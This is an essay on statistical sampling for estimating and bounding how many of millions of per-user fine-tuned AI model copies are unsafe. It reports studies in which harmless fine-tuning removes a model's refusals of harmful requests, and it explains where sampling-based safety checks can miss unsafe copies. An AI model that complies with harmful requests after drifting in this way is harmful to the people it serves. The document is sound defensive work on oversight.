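# Statistical Sampling for Finding Rare Unsafe Copies Among Millions of Personalized AI Models

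## Personalized copies and the sampling problem

A personalized AI model is a version of a language model that a provider has adapted to one person or team. Some companies now aim to train a separate version for every user. A provider that did this for millions of people could not examine each version thoroughly, so it would have to judge the whole collection from a sample. Statistical sampling addresses how many versions to test, how to pick them, and what finding no unsafe versions in the sample implies about the rest. Nobody appears to have published a sampling study of a real collection of per-user models. The figures for such collections are therefore worked examples, while those for single models come from experiments.

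### Notes and weights

A language model's weights and context determine what it writes. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and the context is the text the model receives with each request. Personalization can change either.

Most personalization acts on the context. The provider keeps a file of notes about the user, or a searchable index of the user's documents, and adds the relevant parts to each request. In *User as Engram*, Li describes this as the usual arrangement today. ChatGPT stores details about its users in roughly this way, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. The legal AI company Harvey lets lawyers manage their saved preferences, and its product cites any preference that shapes an answer. All users still share the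 same model weights, so deleting a user's notes removes the personalization.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the user's own material and so changes its weights. Part of the motive is cost, because a model trained on a user's documents does not need them in its context. *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is* (Morris, 2025) compared the output of one H100 chip running a small Llama model at two context lengths. The chip produced 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, but only 130 a second with 128,000.

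Storing a complete set of changed weights for each user would be very expensive, so developers usually train an adapter: a small set of added weights that modifies a large model whose original weights stay frozen. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 32 needs about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. B usually starts at zero, so each user's version begins exactly equal to the base model and departs from it as training proceeds.

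Morris gives the example of a base model with ten billion weights, adjusted by an adapter with ten million trained weights. At two bytes per weight, each adapter takes 20 megabytes, so adapters for ten million users take 200 terabytes. Ten million full models would take a thousand times that. Adapters also let a provider serve many users from one running base model, which is what makes a separate version for each user affordable.

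Strictly, a *copy* here means one user's version of a model, with its own changed weights or adapter. Two users of identical weights can still see different behavior because their stored notes differ. The same sampling logic covers that case, provided the tester loads each sampled user's notes along with the model.

### What companies were building in 2026

Engram, a startup founded in 2025, has been the most open about aiming to give each user their own model weights. It launched on June 23, 2026 with $98 million in funding, according to *Engram Launches with $98M* (2026) by Venture Capital Access Online. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin described a world where everyone has their own model, and chief executive Dan Biderman spoke of hundreds of millions of personalized models.

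Engram's current models are more modest. Lin said the company builds per-team models inside shared workspaces, mostly by training several types of adapters. Biderman said that the technology would work equally well for individuals, but that teams came first because they collect their information in a more disciplined way. The company's first product is an interface through which software agents work in large shared workspaces, according to AI Engineer's *Engram*, a profile based on company sources checked in late August 2026. At that point the work with Microsoft 365 was still a pilot. Notion's co-founder said at the launch that Notion was testing Engram's models inside its custom agents. With Harvey, Engram was developing models that find precedents across a law firm's cases. That research combined trained weights with structured notes and document search, so one product can evidently use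 both kinds of personalization.

According to Hornstein, First Person Labs, which is backed by the venture capital firm a16z, wants to go further than the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude Code. The company could do this by keeping better notes on each user or by changing the model's weights for each user, so its aim is weak evidence that it will run separate copies.

None of this amounts to millions of individually trained models in public use. The sampling problem is still worth working out early, because the founders say they are aiming for that many and the training involved has a known side effect.

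### How harmless training can make a copy unsafe

Fine-tuning a model on narrow material can damage unrelated abilities. Morris's team trained a model on a 3M financial report until it could reproduce the report perfectly, then asked it for a poem about 3M. The model answered only "The passage of a passage is a poem." Li found that writing a user's facts into a LoRA adapter also changes how the model handles unrelated text.

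One ability at risk is refusing harmful requests. Developers train chat models to do this, but further training can undo it even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. The concern goes back to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among others as showing that about 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic content does not help in these cases because the data contains none.

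The most detailed recent measurements are in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, published in September 2026 by Guo, Chen and colleagues. They fine-tuned two standard chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on examples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and another AI model judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over two training runs.

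| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights trained | 100 examples, adapter only | 5,000 examples, all weights trained | 5,000 examples, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.27 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.88 | 9.09 |

When all the weights could change, training on 100 harmless examples took Llama from refusing nearly all harmful requests to complying with three in four. Training on Dolly, a different harmless dataset, had a similar effect, with Llama complying with 66.9% of harmful requests and Qwen with 73.6%. General knowledge declined much less. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 69.7%, so a user could easily still find such a copy useful.

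The adapter columns matter more for a fleet like the one Engram describes, and they are less alarming. With 100 examples, neither standard model got worse. With 5,000, Llama became unsafe by almost any standard, while Qwen barely changed. The adapter runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the comparison does not isolate the adapter's effect. From the table, I would expect risk in a fleet to depend heavily on the base model and on how much data each user has given their copy.

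The choice of training examples also affects how unsafe a model becomes. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how strongly each pulled the weights in the same direction as openly harmful training data. Training Llama on the 100 lowest-ranked examples still led to 52.7% unsafe responses, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A provider that filtered its users' data this way would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

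Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved in a direction associated with harmful behavior. During the early, fast part of this drift, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed but the score fell below 1, so a copy can test well when it is already close to becoming unsafe.

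These experiments covered a few models with seven or eight billion weights and a couple of public datasets. They show that a copy can become unsafe without anyone intending it, but not how often that would happen among real users. If a provider's training method made nearly every copy unsafe, testing a handful of copies would reveal the problem. The problem is harder to detect if the method works for almost everyone and only the rare user's data makes their copy unsafe.

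### Fleet, prevalence and sample

The *fleet* is the set of all personalized copies that one provider runs. The worked examples all use the same imagined fleet of 10 million copies. If a thorough test of one copy took ten minutes of machine time, testing every copy once would take about 190 machine-years, and many copies would have trained further before the tests were done.

An *unsafe copy* is a copy whose rate of harmful behavior, under stated conditions, exceeds a stated threshold. The provider chooses both the conditions and the threshold, and these choices can change which copies count as unsafe. In the results of Guo and colleagues, with a threshold of 10% unsafe responses on HEx-PHI, the Llama adapter trained on 5,000 examples is unsafe (44.8%) and the Qwen adapter is safe (9.09%). With a threshold of 5%, the Qwen adapter is also unsafe, but so are both original models before any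 personalization. A provider has to fix the definition before counting unsafe copies, and has to allow for errors in the test, which can miss an unsafe copy or flag a safe one.

*Prevalence* is the fraction of copies in the fleet that are unsafe. It differs from the percentages in the table above, which describe how often one copy misbehaves. A fleet of 10 million copies could have a prevalence of 0.01%, or 1,000 unsafe copies, even if each of them complied with most harmful requests.

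To estimate what share of copies are unsafe without testing them all, the provider draws a *random sample*. In the simplest form, a computer picks copies from a complete list so that every copy has the same chance of selection. Copies whose users complained, volunteered, or happened to be online may be unsafe more or less often than the rest, and no formula can correct for an unknown difference.

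From the sample, the provider computes an *upper confidence bound* on prevalence, a limit calculated so that it falls below the true value in at most a stated share of samples, such as 5%. If the 95% upper bound is 0.1%, that means at most 10,000 unsafe copies in the imagined fleet. The 95% describes how often the method's bounds hold over many repeated samples, not the probability that this particular fleet is within the bound. Nor does the bound mean that any single user's copy has passed a test.

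### Three tasks that need different designs

A provider might want to bound the fraction of copies that are unsafe, decide whether to release a group of copies, or find the unsafe ones. One round of testing may not do all three.

The most modest aim is to put an upper bound on the fraction of copies that are unsafe. A provider can report a bound such as "at most 0.1%" to a regulator or compare it with last month's. The provider has to choose how many copies to sample and how certain it wants to be of the bound.

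Suppose the provider has retrained 200,000 copies overnight with a new version of its training software and must either release them all or hold them all back. Before the test results arrive, it needs to set a threshold for how many unsafe copies it will accept in the sample. This rule can fail by letting a bad batch through or by blocking a good one, and making both failures rare requires a larger sample. A bound on the prevalence of unsafe copies does not by itself determine the threshold.

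Finding the unsafe copies is a different problem from estimating their prevalence, because a sample leaves most of the fleet unexamined. If 10,000 of the 10 million copies are unsafe, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them. That may be enough to estimate prevalence, but it leaves about 9,997 unsafe copies running, perhaps including some that their users made unsafe on purpose. To find the rest, the provider needs a signal that takes little enough computation to measure for every copy. It can then run its thorough tests on the copies where the signal is high.

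Repairing every copy might not replace the search, because the repair may not last in a copy that keeps learning. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe responses back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. But they had also prepared a version of Llama with 256 additional safety examples, which started at 0% unsafe responses. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate rose to 24.5% when they trained an adapter and 85.7% when they trained all the weights.

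## How many copies must be tested to bound the unsafe fraction

Suppose for now that testing a copy always gives the right answer. Real tests make mistakes, so a provider would need larger samples than the ones calculated here.

### A sample with no unsafe copies

Let p be the prevalence. A copy picked at random is safe with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n copies picked at random are all safe is

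(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the fleet is unsafe, a sample of 100 copies will contain no unsafe ones about 90% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time. At 2,995 copies, the chance drops just below 5%. A provider that tests 2,995 copies and finds none unsafe can therefore report a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the unsafe fraction, because a fleet that bad or worse would produce that result less than one time in 20.

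To find the sample size for any other bound, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for n, rounding up:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Solving for p instead gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n clean tests. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) simplifies this to about 3/n, since ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Scholz considers it accurate from about 100 tests upward.

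| Upper bound on prevalence | Unsafe copies in a fleet of 10 million | Tests for 95% confidence | Rule of three | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 299,572 | 300,000 | 460,515 |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. At ten minutes per test and 95% confidence, a bound of 0.1% takes 21 days of machine time and a bound of 0.01% takes 208 days.

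The same arithmetic applies to the prompts in a safety test of a single model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied it to eight test suites. Seven had the 299 prompts needed for a bound of 1%, but none had the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that responded harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts would still have a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT suite. The largest suite had 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it supports a bound of 0.14%.

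For much stricter targets, sampling alone is impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a program to one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. The paper proposes proving that the program cannot fail on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the rest is a fraction w of the original inputs, the required sample shrinks to w times its original size.

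A provider could also exclude copies whose training has not started from the sample. Those copies are still identical to the base model, so they are safe if it is. Suppose that 8 million of the 10 million copies have not started training. To show that the fleet has at most 1,000 unsafe copies, the provider would need to show that at most 0.05% of the other 2 million are unsafe. That takes 5,990 tests that find no unsafe copies, instead of 29,956.

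### Why the size of the fleet hardly matters

The formula does not include the number of copies in the fleet, because a random pick has the same chance p of being unsafe whether it comes from 100,000 copies or 10 million. Fleet size matters only because testers do not test the same copy twice. Each safe copy they set aside raises the unsafe share of the rest, but the effect is tiny when the sample is a small part of the fleet.

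Plant inspectors have the same problem with shipments, and their tables show that shipment size quickly comes to matter less as shipments grow. *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a standard from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of detecting a 0.1% infestation. Inspectors must examine 950 units in a shipment of 1,000, 2,588 in a shipment of 10,000, and 2,972 in a shipment of 200,000. For the fleet of 10 million copies, the exact answer is 2,994, one less than the simple formula gives. EPPO recommends that formula whenever the sample is under 5% of the shipment.

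Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* examines larger populations for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Detecting a 3% defect rate with 95% confidence requires a sample of 99 items from an inventory of 15,000, and the sample would still be 99 for an inventory of 10 million.

Testing a fixed percentage of copies is therefore a poor rule. EPPO gives the example of trucks on which 10% of the boxes are infested. Inspectors who open 2% of the boxes will detect the infestation only 19% of the time on a truck with 100 boxes. On a truck with 3,000 boxes they will detect it 99.8% of the time, but they will have to open 60 boxes, when 29 would give them a 95% chance.

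### Looking for a small number of unsafe copies

Fleet size matters a great deal when the provider cares about the number of unsafe copies rather than the fraction. Ten unsafe copies are 0.1% of a fleet of 10,000, but only 0.0001% of a fleet of 10 million. For a single unsafe copy among 10 million, the rule of three gives 30 million tests, three times the number of copies. The rule fails here because it assumes an infinite fleet.

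A better formula starts from the unsafe copies. Let N be the number of copies in the fleet and D the number that are unsafe. If the provider tests n copies, any particular unsafe copy escapes testing with probability 1 − n/N. If the D escapes were independent, the chance that every unsafe copy escaped would be (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/D))

The escapes are not quite independent. Once one unsafe copy is known to be among the N − n untested copies, there is slightly less room there for the next. The exact chance that all D escape is the hypergeometric probability

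[(N − n)/N] × [(N − n − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)]

No simple formula gives the n that brings this down to 0.05, but a computer can find it by trying values. Each factor after the first is a little smaller than 1 − n/N, so the approximation overstates the chance of missing every unsafe copy and gives a slightly larger n than needed. The table compares the exact and approximate results for the fleet of 10 million.

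| Unsafe copies | Share of the fleet that is unsafe | Tests, approximate formula | Tests, exact calculation | Share of the fleet tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 29,913 | 29,912 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 295,131 | 295,130 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 2,588,656 | 2,588,655 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.00001% | 9,500,000 | 9,500,000 | 95% |

If 1,000 copies are unsafe, the result is almost the same as before. If ten are unsafe, the provider must test a quarter of all copies. If only one is unsafe, the sample includes it with probability n/N, so a 95% chance of catching it requires testing 95% of all copies, which would take 181 machine-years.

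Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material, use the same approximation. They work out D from the amount of material that someone would want to divert. In one example from the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982), 75 of 12,000 containers have false records, and the formula gives 470 tests. A closer approximation in the manual replaces N with N − (D − 1)/2 and gives 469. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation never saved the IAEA more than three samples in any case relevant to its inspections.

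Some other shortcuts call for too few tests when the population is small. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) compares two methods that Sandia National Laboratories had used to plan tests of nuclear weapons. For 90% confidence that at least 95 of 100 weapons work, one method called for 32 tests when the correct number was 37. It had in effect assumed one more defective weapon than the plan allowed, which made defects look easier to find. Wendelberger describes a similar error in software that accepts a fractional number of defects. Three percent of 78 items is 2.34 items, and using that figure gives a sample of 56 when the right answer is 58. A provider with millions of copies can ignore these errors, but they could matter to a company checking the 78 copies that its own staff use.

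### When the sample contains unsafe copies

If the sample does contain unsafe copies, the provider can still compute a bound, though a higher one. The standard method dates from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Suppose that the provider finds x unsafe copies in n tests. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence p at which a sample of that size would contain x or fewer unsafe copies exactly 5% of the time:

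Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to x

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. When x is zero, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the zero-failure formula again. For other values of x, a spreadsheet can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

When unsafe copies are rare, an approximate upper bound on the unsafe fraction is a constant divided by the sample size n, as in the rule of three. Scholz gives the constant as 4.74 if the sample contains one unsafe copy and 6.30 if it contains two. The table applies the method to a sample of 30,000 from the fleet of 10 million.

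| Unsafe copies found in 30,000 | Simple estimate for the fleet | 95% upper bound on prevalence | Upper bound in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 330 | 0.016% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 670 | 0.021% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 0.035% | 3,500 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 0.057% | 5,700 |

The simple estimate assumes that the unsafe fraction among all copies equals the fraction in the sample. If the sample contains only one or two unsafe copies, this estimate is very uncertain, so the upper bound is far above it. The Concorde is an extreme case in Scholz's accident statistics, with one fatal crash in about 83,000 departures up to 2001. Its estimated rate is 12 crashes per million departures, but the 95% upper bound is 57 per million.

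The Clopper–Pearson method is designed to be conservative. Because the number of unsafe copies in a sample must be a whole number, the method's reliability cannot be exactly 95% for every possible prevalence, and where it differs, it is higher. Some statisticians prefer methods that give tighter bounds but whose reliability varies around 95%. Scholz still uses Clopper–Pearson for rare and serious events, and I think it makes sense for unsafe copies too.

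If a provider tests only the minimum number of copies, a single unsafe one in the sample will prevent it from reporting the bound. Suppose the fleet has 200 unsafe copies, a fifth of the 1,000 that a 0.01% bound allows. A sample of 29,956 still has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Allowing for two unsafe copies in the sample, which quality control would call an acceptance number of two, raises the required sample to about 63,000.

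### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only to copies on the list the provider sampled from. If an old storage system holds 100,000 copies that are not on the list, all of them could be unsafe without affecting the result.

The selection also has to be random. EPPO warns against "tailgate inspection", in which inspectors look only at the goods they can easily reach. A provider would make a similar mistake if it tested whichever copies were already loaded in memory, since those belong to its most active users and have probably had the most training. EPPO also tells inspectors looking for quarantine pests to focus on suspicious items, such as wet patches on potato bags. This makes them more likely to find pests, but the formulas above no longer apply to the resulting sample.

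The calculation describes the fleet at one moment. If testing takes weeks and the copies keep learning, the fleet will change between the first test and the last. The provider can avoid this problem by saving all the sampled copies at the start and testing the saved versions. The bound would then be valid for the day of the snapshot, but not for later days. At 20 megabytes per adapter, 30,000 saved copies would take up only 600 gigabytes.

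The copies do not have to become unsafe independently. One faulty software update might make 1,000 copies unsafe at once, but a random sample from the snapshot's list is as likely to find them as it would be if each had become unsafe for a separate reason.

Clustering matters if the provider picks copies in groups. Suppose it stores the fleet in 10,000 blocks of 1,000 copies, and all 1,000 unsafe copies are in the same block. Testing 30,000 copies picked one by one would catch at least one unsafe copy about 95% of the time. Testing every copy in 30 randomly chosen blocks also covers 30,000 copies, but would catch an unsafe one only 0.3% of the time. EPPO recommends a different formula when inspectors examine whole boxes and the pests may be clustered.

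All of these bounds also assume that the provider chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose a provider wants to report that fewer than 0.01% of copies are unsafe, and tests 30,000. If it finds an unsafe copy, it extends the sample to 47,400, where one unsafe copy would still support the bound. If it has found two by then, it continues to 63,000, where two would still support it. Each sample size would be valid if chosen in advance. But if the true prevalence is 0.01%, a provider that allows itself all three attempts will wrongly report success 9.4% of the time, not 5%.

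In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound for testers who want to check results as they come in and stop when satisfied. The bound applies to the chance that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen, but the betting argument it builds on also works for bounding the fraction of copies that are unsafe.

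A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and, before each test, bets that the copy will be safe, at odds that would be fair if exactly 0.01% of copies were unsafe. If the true fraction is at least that high, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. So if the gambler reaches $20, the provider can stop testing and report an upper bound of 0.01% with 95% confidence, no matter how often it has checked the gambler's total.

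The number of tests needed depends on the size of the bets. A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches $20 after 29,959 clean tests, three more than the ordinary plan needs, but a single unsafe copy wipes out nearly all the money. A gambler who stakes half needs about 59,900 clean tests. An unsafe copy then halves the money, and it takes about 13,900 more clean tests to make up the loss. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes, so the tester does not have to choose one.

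### What 95% confidence means

A 95% bound means that if the fleet's unsafe fraction were above the bound, a sample with this few unsafe copies would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the fleet is within the bound, given the sample, need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common fleets above the bound are.

For example, suppose that each training update either leaves every copy safe or makes 0.1% of copies unsafe. The provider tests 2,995 copies after an update and finds nothing. That always happens after a good update and happens 5% of the time after a bad one. If one update in 100 is bad, the probability that this one was bad is

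(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.05%

If nine updates in ten are bad, the same calculation gives 31%. The sample and the 95% bound are identical in the two cases.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, show that a procedure's confidence level can differ greatly from the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. In one example, a procedure takes two measurements from a population. If the first is larger, it reports that the population's average could be any number, and otherwise it reports an empty range. Half of these reports will contain the true average, so this is a 50% confidence procedure, even though anyone who sees a particular report knows for certain whether it is right.

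Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, rejected reading the confidence level as the probability that the bound holds. The statistician Arthur Bowley objected at the time that this left out what people wanted to know, and wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". If a sample contains no unsafe copies, either the bound holds or something improbable has happened. Bowley argued that deciding between two such explanations takes a judgment about what was likely beforehand.

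A Bayesian calculation includes that judgment as a prior, a probability distribution for the prevalence before any tests. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts roughly like having already seen *a* unsafe copies in *a* + *b* tests. After finding *x* unsafe copies in *n* tests, the provider updates it to Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). If the prior was reasonable, there is a 95% probability that the prevalence is below the 95th percentile of this new distribution.

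Choosing the prior is the hard part. The common Beta(1, 1) prior treats every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 29,956 clean tests, it gives a 95% limit of 0.01%, or 1,000 copies, the same as the ordinary bound. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice, gives a limit of about 640 copies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that supposedly neutral priors disagree like this when a sample contains no failures. It also calls such priors unrealistic, since both of these assign a 50% probability to more than half of all cases being failures. That would be too pessimistic for most fleets, but given the results of Guo and colleagues, I would not rule it out for a new training method that changes all the weights.

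Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge when estimating the bound. In their main example, 167 patients have received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction, and the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. A prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance of being below 0.75% lowers the bound to 0.11%. Most of that improvement comes from the belief that the new agent resembles the old one.

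A provider could save tests in the same way. If its experience with earlier fleets justified a prior of Beta(1, 10,000), then 20,000 clean tests would give a 95% limit of about 0.01%, because the prior is equivalent to another 10,000 clean tests. But the provider would have to show that the old experience still applied. A new base model or training method could make it irrelevant, and a provider would most want to test after such a change.

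The Bayesian calculation also gives a full distribution for the unsafe fraction, which is more useful for making decisions than a single bound. With the Beta(1, 1) prior and 29,956 clean tests, the mean of this distribution corresponds to about 330 unsafe copies, which is a better figure for estimating expected harm than the bound of 1,000.

Using the upper bound for everything can even make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was just under 2% when calculated with the upper bound for the test's false positive rate, but about 5% with the average of the Bayesian distribution.

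A provider has an incentive to choose a prior that makes its fleet look safe, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the ordinary bound as well, or for the result under several priors.

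## Accepting or rejecting a whole batch of copies

Acceptance sampling is a method from factory quality control for using test results to decide whether to release or hold back a whole batch, such as the 200,000 copies retrained overnight in the earlier example. The provider chooses a sample size n and an *acceptance number* c in advance, then tests n copies picked at random from the batch. It accepts the batch if at most c of them are unsafe and rejects it otherwise.

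NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* points out that the purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. The provider can still use the same tests to compute a bound on the share of unsafe copies, but it does not need that bound to accept or reject the batch.

### From telephone parts to military standards

Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, began using such plans in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) protected the buyer by setting a limit on the chance that a lot with too many defects would be accepted. They then looked for the plan that met this limit with the least inspection.

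During the Second World War the US military used the method on bullets, which inspectors cannot test without destroying. Manufacturers feared that the military would reject good lots over one or two defects in a small sample. According to Quality Digest, a research group at Columbia University therefore redesigned the sampling tables around a defect level at which lots would usually pass. Their work became MIL-STD-105, whose last version is the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989).

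Quality Magazine reports that the department canceled the standard in 1995, after its use had spread well beyond military purchasing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of one of its civilian successors, ISO 2859-1, in January 2026. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) covers maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so the method does not require a physical product.

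### Two kinds of mistake

The chance of accepting a batch is the probability that a sample of n copies contains c or fewer unsafe ones, which comes from the same sum as the Clopper–Pearson bound. The plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots this chance against the batch's true prevalence. The curve starts at 100% for a batch with no unsafe copies and falls as prevalence rises. Only testing every copy would make it drop straight down at the highest prevalence the provider will allow. With a sample, the curve slopes, so some batches on each side of that limit get the wrong decision.

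The provider chooses a plan by picking two points on the curve. One is the *acceptable quality limit* (AQL), a prevalence low enough that the provider wants to accept nearly every batch at that level. The chance of rejecting a batch at the AQL is the *producer's risk*. Such a rejection wastes a night of training, delays the update for users, and takes up staff time looking for a fault that may not exist.

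The *rejectable quality level* (RQL) is a prevalence high enough that the provider wants to reject nearly every batch that has it. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a batch with that prevalence. The consumers here are the users, some of whom would then receive unsafe copies that the provider believes it has controlled. Dodge and Romig's tables set the consumer's risk at 10%, but the examples here use 5% to match the 95% bounds above.

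An AQL by itself gives users very little protection. In the Department of Defense standard, the smallest sample for an AQL of 0.1% is 125 units, with no defects allowed. A batch in which 1% of copies were unsafe, ten times the AQL, would pass this test 28% of the time. The standard states that the AQL does not give the chance of accepting a single batch, and refers users to the curve for that.

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes once submitted, not the share of released batches that are bad. Dodge and Romig thought buyers would prefer a guarantee about that share, but it depends on how often the producer submits bad batches, which may not be known in advance. They limited the consumer's risk instead.

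### Three plans with the same protection

Suppose the provider sets the RQL at 0.1%, or 200 unsafe copies in the batch of 200,000, and wants a consumer's risk of 5%. It could test 2,995 copies and allow no unsafe ones, test 4,742 and allow one, or test 6,294 and allow two. The table gives the chance that each plan accepts the batch.

| Unsafe copies in the batch | Prevalence | 2,995 tests, c = 0 | 4,742 tests, c = 1 | 6,294 tests, c = 2 |
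|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The plans perform alike at a prevalence of 0.1% but very differently on better batches. If the AQL is 0.01%, the producer's risk is 26% when the provider allows no unsafe copies, 8% when it allows one, and 3% when it allows two. A provider that released one batch a week, each with a prevalence of 0.01%, would wrongly hold back about 13 batches a year under the smallest plan and about one under the largest. The US Department of Agriculture's *7 CFR Part 42* describes plans that accept lots at the AQL about 95% of the time, a rate that only the largest of these three plans reaches.

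A plan with a larger sample can be worse for users in some cases. A batch with 100 unsafe copies passes 39% of the time under the plan that allows two unsafe copies in the sample, compared with 22% under the plan that allows none. If the provider considers that batch's rate of 0.05% too high, it should lower the RQL to 0.05%, which roughly doubles every sample size.

The plan with the smallest sample can require the most inspection once rejected lots are counted. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, assumed that inspectors would examine every remaining piece in a rejected lot. In their example, lots of 1,000 pieces normally have 0.45% defects, and the buyer wants protection against lots with 3%. If the plan allows no defects in the sample, inspectors sample only 75 pieces, but 29% of normal lots fail, so they inspect an average of 340 pieces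 per lot. Allowing two defects requires a sample of 170 but lowers the average to 205. Allowing six requires a sample of 325, and the average is also 325 because almost no normal lots fail.

The pattern is stronger for the batch of 200,000, because a false alarm means testing many more copies. If prevalence is normally 0.01% and the provider fully tests every rejected batch, it runs an average of about 54,000 tests per batch when it allows no unsafe copies in the sample, 21,000 when it allows one, and 11,400 when it allows two. The minimum is about 9,300, with three allowed in a sample of 7,750. Allowing four raises the average to 9,600.

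This calculation requires a guess at the normal prevalence, and a provider with a new training method will not have a good one. A wrong guess makes testing more expensive than necessary but does not change the consumer's risk, which depends only on n, c and the RQL.

### Double sampling

A provider can often tell early in testing that a batch is very good or very bad, and can save tests by stopping then. In *double sampling*, it tests a first sample and draws a second only if the first result is unclear.

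For example, the provider tests 3,500 copies, accepts the batch if none are unsafe, and rejects it if three or more are. If it finds one or two, it tests another 3,500 and accepts the batch if the total is still at most two. A batch with 0.1% unsafe copies passes about 5% of the time, and a batch with 0.01% fails 3% of the time, almost the same risks as with the single sample of 6,294. But at 0.01% the provider needs the second sample only 29% of the time, so it runs about 4,500 tests on average, 28% fewer than with the single sample. Dodge and Romig reported reductions of more than 10% in most practical cases and as much as 50% in some.

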